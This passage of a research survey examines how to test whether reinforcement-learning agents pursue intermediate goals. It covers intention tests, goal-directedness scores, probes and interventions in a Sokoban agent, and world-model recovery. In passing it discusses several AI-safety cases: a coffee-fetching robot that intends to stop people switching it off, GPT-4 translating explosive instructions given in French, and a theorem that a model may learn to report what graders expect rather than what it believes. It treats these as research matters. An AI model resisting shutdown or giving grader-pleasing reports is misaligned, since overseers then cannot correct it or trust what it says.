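These figures measure which robot people preferred, not whether they understood either robot's plan. They don't even show that people valued the choice of question, since anyone who dislikes answering 22 questions would prefer the same robot. Including a third robot that asked one irrelevant question would have helped to show whether people cared which question was asked or just wanted fewer questions. The participants' answers to the robots' questions are more informative about understanding. Only 68.1% matched the best way to carry out the task, and nearly everyone was wrong about loading the coffee beans. The scenarios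 encouraged such mistakes, but the mistakes still show how much a person's understanding of a task can differ from the robot's model of it.

Explanations, like instructions, can leave out intermediate goals that the listener then fills in wrongly. A robot's designer might say "It will fetch the box" and not mention that the robot will go through the window, because that seems obvious to the designer. The owner then assumes the robot will use the door. A good explanation has to mention the intermediate goals that its particular listener wouldn't expect.

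### The missing test of causal subgoals

Studies with people are uncommon in this field. Saulières counts 238 papers published up to 2024 that deal directly with explaining reinforcement learning agents, and only 55 of them include a user study of their method. Saulières also finds no unified way of comparing methods, and describes a common division of evaluations into those with experts doing real work, those with ordinary people doing simpler tasks, and those that use a formal measure and no people. Stein's travel distances are in the last group, as are the rule counts that Emunds and colleagues used for their game-playing agents. The studies of mazes, Pac-Man, the damaged building and the two robots all used simpler tasks.

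None of the studies described here tested whether hearing about a causal subgoal helps people more than hearing about another state on the same route. To test this in the locked room, researchers could tell one group "it is getting the steel key", a second "it is crossing the doormat" and a third "it is turning on the lamp". They would then change the room and ask everyone what the robot will do. If somebody moves the steel key to another hook, the robot should go to the new hook, but it should carry on as before if somebody removes the bulb from the lamp. People could also estimate the robot's chance of success before and after it reaches the state they heard about, and the researchers could compare these estimates with the true values, such as 0.72 and 0.8 for the key.

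Keys and doors are too familiar for a fair test, because people in every group would guess what the key is for. The experiment would need invented objects whose effects participants could learn only from the explanation.

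## Testing whether a trained agent pursues an intermediate goal

People can understand an explanation and still learn something false about the agent. For example, suppose a robot with a magnet in its arm brushes past a hook on its way to the door, and the steel key on the hook sticks to the magnet. By the tests described earlier, holding the key causes the robot's success, but the robot was never aiming for the key. The explanation "It is getting the key" correctly describes what happens but misstates the robot's aim.

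### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that action just as good as the one the agent chose. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the payment, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He didn't intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

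The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, which is a structural causal model with some variables marked as decisions and others as utilities. An agent with policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$E_\pi[U] \le E_{\hat\pi}\big[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as under } \pi \text{, in circumstances } W\big].$$

$W$ is a set of random circumstances, such as those in which the robot's grip holds. Both $Y$ and $W$ must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would satisfy the inequality.

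For the robot that goes for the steel key, the left side of the inequality is 0.72. Going for the brass key is worth 0.57. Suppose we fix "holding the steel key", so that the robot ends up with that key in the same 90% of cases even if it goes for the brass one. Going for the brass key is then worth at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the robot intends to hold the steel key. Fixing either "the lamp is on" or "has crossed the doormat" instead leaves the value at 0.57, so the robot intends neither. Fixing the key and the lamp together would also satisfy the inequality, but the minimality condition removes the lamp because the key alone is enough.

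$Y$ can contain several outcomes because one may not be enough to motivate the action. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if giving achieved only one of these.

The definition applies to the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. If the magnetic robot's model doesn't connect the key with the door, the robot doesn't intend to hold the key. A robot intends to light the lamp if the lamp opens the lock in its model, even though it doesn't in reality.

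It follows that an agent intends its instrumental goals. For example, a robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and keep people from switching it off before it finishes. It intends all three, because it could skip any step whose outcome was certain to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility, though such a path doesn't prove that the agent intends the outcome.

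### The unlocked door

A trained network's model of the world is hard to read, so Ward and colleagues add a test based on behaviour. They fix the outcome in the real environment and observe whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the agent acts optimally after every such intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility.

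Fixing the key shows whether the robot aims to have it, but not whether the key is a means or an end. To test that, the experimenter can unlock the door and see whether the robot still fetches the key.

| What the robot is doing | Steel key already in its gripper | Door unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the key in order to get the box | Skips the hook | Skips the hook |
| Getting the key for its own sake | Skips the hook | Goes to the hook |
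| Repeating a route from training | Goes to the hook | Goes to the hook |

The second test works because fetching the key lowers the robot's chance of success. A robot that walks through the unlocked door always succeeds, while one that goes to the hook first fails one time in ten. If fetching the key carried no risk or other penalty, a robot that pursued only the box might fetch it anyway. A visit to the hook is also ambiguous if the robot has never seen an unlocked door, since it may not distinguish that door from a locked one.

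Ward and colleagues apply their test to agents that play the video game *CoinRun*. Some agents were trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course, which is evidence that they intended to get the coin.

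An experimenter who fixes an outcome has to avoid telling the agent anything else, because the extra information can also change its behaviour. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Under the test, this refusal would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the extra sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

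### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), shows how much better a hypothesised goal predicts an agent's choices than uniform guessing does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} E_\pi\Big[\sum_D \big(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{what the agent observes}) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\big)\Big].$$

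The sum is over the agent's decisions, and $|D|$ is the number of actions available at each. There is one candidate $\pi'$ for each level of competence at pursuing the goal $U$, and it is the most random prediction of the agent's actions consistent with that level. For a single decision, this prediction gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{expected utility})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more competent agent.

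In their example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69.

The robot that always goes for the steel key has three options, so its highest possible score is log 3, or 1.10.

| Hypothesised goal | Expected utility of steel, brass, window | Best prediction for steel | MEG |
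|---|---|---|---|
| Have the box | 0.72, 0.57, 0.5 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Hold the steel key | 0.9, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Hold either key | 0.9, 0.95, 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Cross the doormat | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

MEG rules out the doormat and counts against "hold either key", but it can't distinguish the box from the steel key. "Light the lamp" would score 1.10 as well. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general result that partly explains this. If decisions affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the agent looks at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome.

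A narrower goal can even have a higher MEG score than the true reward. In a windy grid with a cliff, the researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four along each edge and computed the best policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell because more policies did well under that reward. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

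Computing the measure requires the ability to run other policies in the environment, and it may be too slow in large environments. The score also depends on which variables the investigator chooses. An agent may score low because it pursues a goal nobody thought to measure. Every deterministic policy gets the highest score if the goal is defined as taking exactly the actions that policy takes.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

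Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The forum post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a maze-solver that may follow good rules of thumb or search systematically. A commenter objects that the two would behave differently in some mazes. That is probably right, but nobody can test every maze, which is a reason to look inside the network.

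Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent that plays *Sokoban* pursues intermediate goals. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid and can't pull the boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no planner. Its network has three layers with a memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick". Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

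The researchers guessed that a planning agent would represent two concepts for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Both labels depend on what happens later, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the game. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the label from a weighted sum of the network's activations.

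The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, and they worked about equally well in all three layers. A probe that used only the 32 numbers for one square did almost as well as one that also used the numbers for the eight surrounding squares. The network therefore stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. Over successive ticks, several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent first plans a direct route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. The researchers also made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During those ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves kept improving as the agent settled more of its plan.

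### Making the agent carry out a different plan

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. In the locked room, a probe could learn to detect that the lamp is on from a robot's camera layer even if the robot's choices never depended on the lamp. Testing whether the agent uses the information requires changing it inside the network and observing whether the agent acts differently.

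Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A probe has learned a list of 32 weights for each direction and for "never". Adding one of these lists to the numbers stored for a square pushes the network towards the corresponding prediction. The researchers added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

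The agent had two routes in 200 levels, and a box had two routes in another 200. The comparison used random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

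The random weights serve as a control, since any disturbance might push the agent off its usual route. They succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between trials. The gap between their success rate and 98.8% is therefore a better measure of the plan's effect than the 98.8% alone. After the change, the probes also detected the new route in the agent's plan, so the agent was not just taking it by accident.

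The researchers found further evidence by saving the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The versions in which the probes worked well were also the ones that solved more levels when given extra computing time.

These plans are more detailed than "get the key". Each arrow is a small intermediate goal, such as pushing the box on a particular square to the right. The interventions changed the route but not the final goal, so they don't show what the agent would do if the boxes no longer needed to reach the targets.

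### Later work on the same architecture

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network with the same design and confirmed that it searches from both ends. They needed no probe, because 59 of the 96 numbers that the three layers store for each square directly represent parts of planned routes, for example that a box on this square will move down. Erasing these 59 numbers at each step lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 percentage points. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 points, and erasing 37 randomly chosen from the 59 lowered it by 41.3 points.

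They also found that some of the network's weights extend a planned route by one square each time they are applied. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The same mechanisms appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

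Their correction is that the probes are "predictive, not causal", because a probe also gives weight to numbers that merely correlate with the plan. When they tried to change the agent's next action, changing the box-route numbers directly worked 86.3% of the time and using a probe worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own route, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The numbers for the agent's route matter only when it isn't pushing a box, but the test included moves when it was. So probes can steer the agent, as Bush and colleagues found, but they don't isolate the numbers that cause its actions.

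The agent takes whichever route connects to a target first, which is usually the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer route. They did not find the penalty of 0.1 points per step in the route numbers, so the mechanism does not support the natural explanation that the agent prefers short routes because they lose fewer points.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

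An investigator who cannot look inside an agent's network can still study the agent's choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, and that this knowledge can be recovered from its choices alone.

The method gives the agent either-or goals. The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so suppose the locked room resets after every attempt. The robot must either turn left and then open the lock with the steel key at most $k$ times in ten tries, or turn right and then open it more than $k$ times. The key works with probability 0.8, so the probability of opening the lock more than 7 times is 0.68, and more than 8 times only 0.38. A competent robot therefore turns right for every $k$ up to 7 and left from 8 onwards.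 With the brass key, it would switch to turning left at 6. The value of $k$ at which the robot switches shows roughly how reliable it takes each key to be, before it has touched the lock.

Longer goals give sharper estimates. If the agent can handle goals with $n$ steps and its chance of success is never more than a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible, the error in an estimated probability $P$ is at most

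$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a perfect agent, $n = 100$ and $P = 0.8$, this is 0.057. Agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action are an exception, and their choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and to agents that can't see the full state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. For deterministic agents, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and the error shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$.

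Lu, Wu and colleagues argue in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that no realistic agent is good at everything. They prove that a non-optimal policy that depends only on the present state and the goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time. Where the agent passes, their bound is much tighter, at 0.005 for the same perfect agent and lock.

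In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reached the key and then the door by a nearly optimal path, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The test needs the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it can only check steps that are already known.

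Together, these theorems sometimes let an investigator recover the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 from a robot's choices and then work out which intermediate states would help it. The theorems don't identify which of those states the robot is pursuing, because a robot that fetches boxes and a robot that hoards keys can have the same knowledge of locks. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Cifuentes's proof gives an extreme case, in which an agent that can't tell any two states apart picks its first action well and then moves at random. The first action reveals a transition probability, but the random moves after it don't pursue any intermediate goal.

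The method also requires an agent that accepts many different goals. Watching a robot that only ever fetches the box provides far less information. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that a world model guides the agent.

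### Several subgoals that fit

If the steel key always hangs under a red sign during training, the goals "go to the red sign", "get the steel key" and "light the lamp" all predict the same movements. Moving the key to another hook distinguishes the first goal from the other two, and removing the bulb distinguishes the second from the third. Each test rules out only the alternatives that somebody thought of. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every minimal combination of outcomes is infeasible in practice, and they base their conclusion about the *CoinRun* agent on the coin alone.

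Looking inside the network doesn't remove the difficulty. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts in advance, which was fairly easy because almost everything that matters in *Sokoban* is a movement on a grid. A probe for "will take the steel key" would also succeed on a network that represents only "will go to the red sign", as long as the key stays under the sign. The intervention would work too, since the robot would go to the same place.

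### A written plan that doesn't drive the action

Language models can write out their plans, so asking the agent about its goals is a possible shortcut. In one test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 had to make a user say "banana" and had information that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". It wrote that it needed "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". This switch supports the claim that "monkey" was an intermediate goal. The written plan matched the behaviour, but the match doesn't show that the plan influenced what the model did.

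Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that such reports are honest. They consider an AI that answers questions about the weather, including some about sunshine, which its developers can't measure. One possible agent honestly reports what it believes, while another predicts which answer the developers would judge to be true. Where the developers can check the facts, both agents give the same answers and earn the same reward, even if every judgement is correct.

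The theorem doesn't establish how likely the other agent is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network itself. It concerns questions about the environment, but the same problem seems at least as serious for questions about the agent's own aims, which developers can't observe either. If graders reward a robot for writing "I am getting the steel key to open the door", it may learn to write this regardless of what actually drives its behavior.

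A written plan needs the same kind of test as the Sokoban agent's arrows. An experimenter can change "steel" to "brass" in the robot's notes before it moves, without changing anything else. If the robot still goes for the steel key, the notes did not determine its choice.
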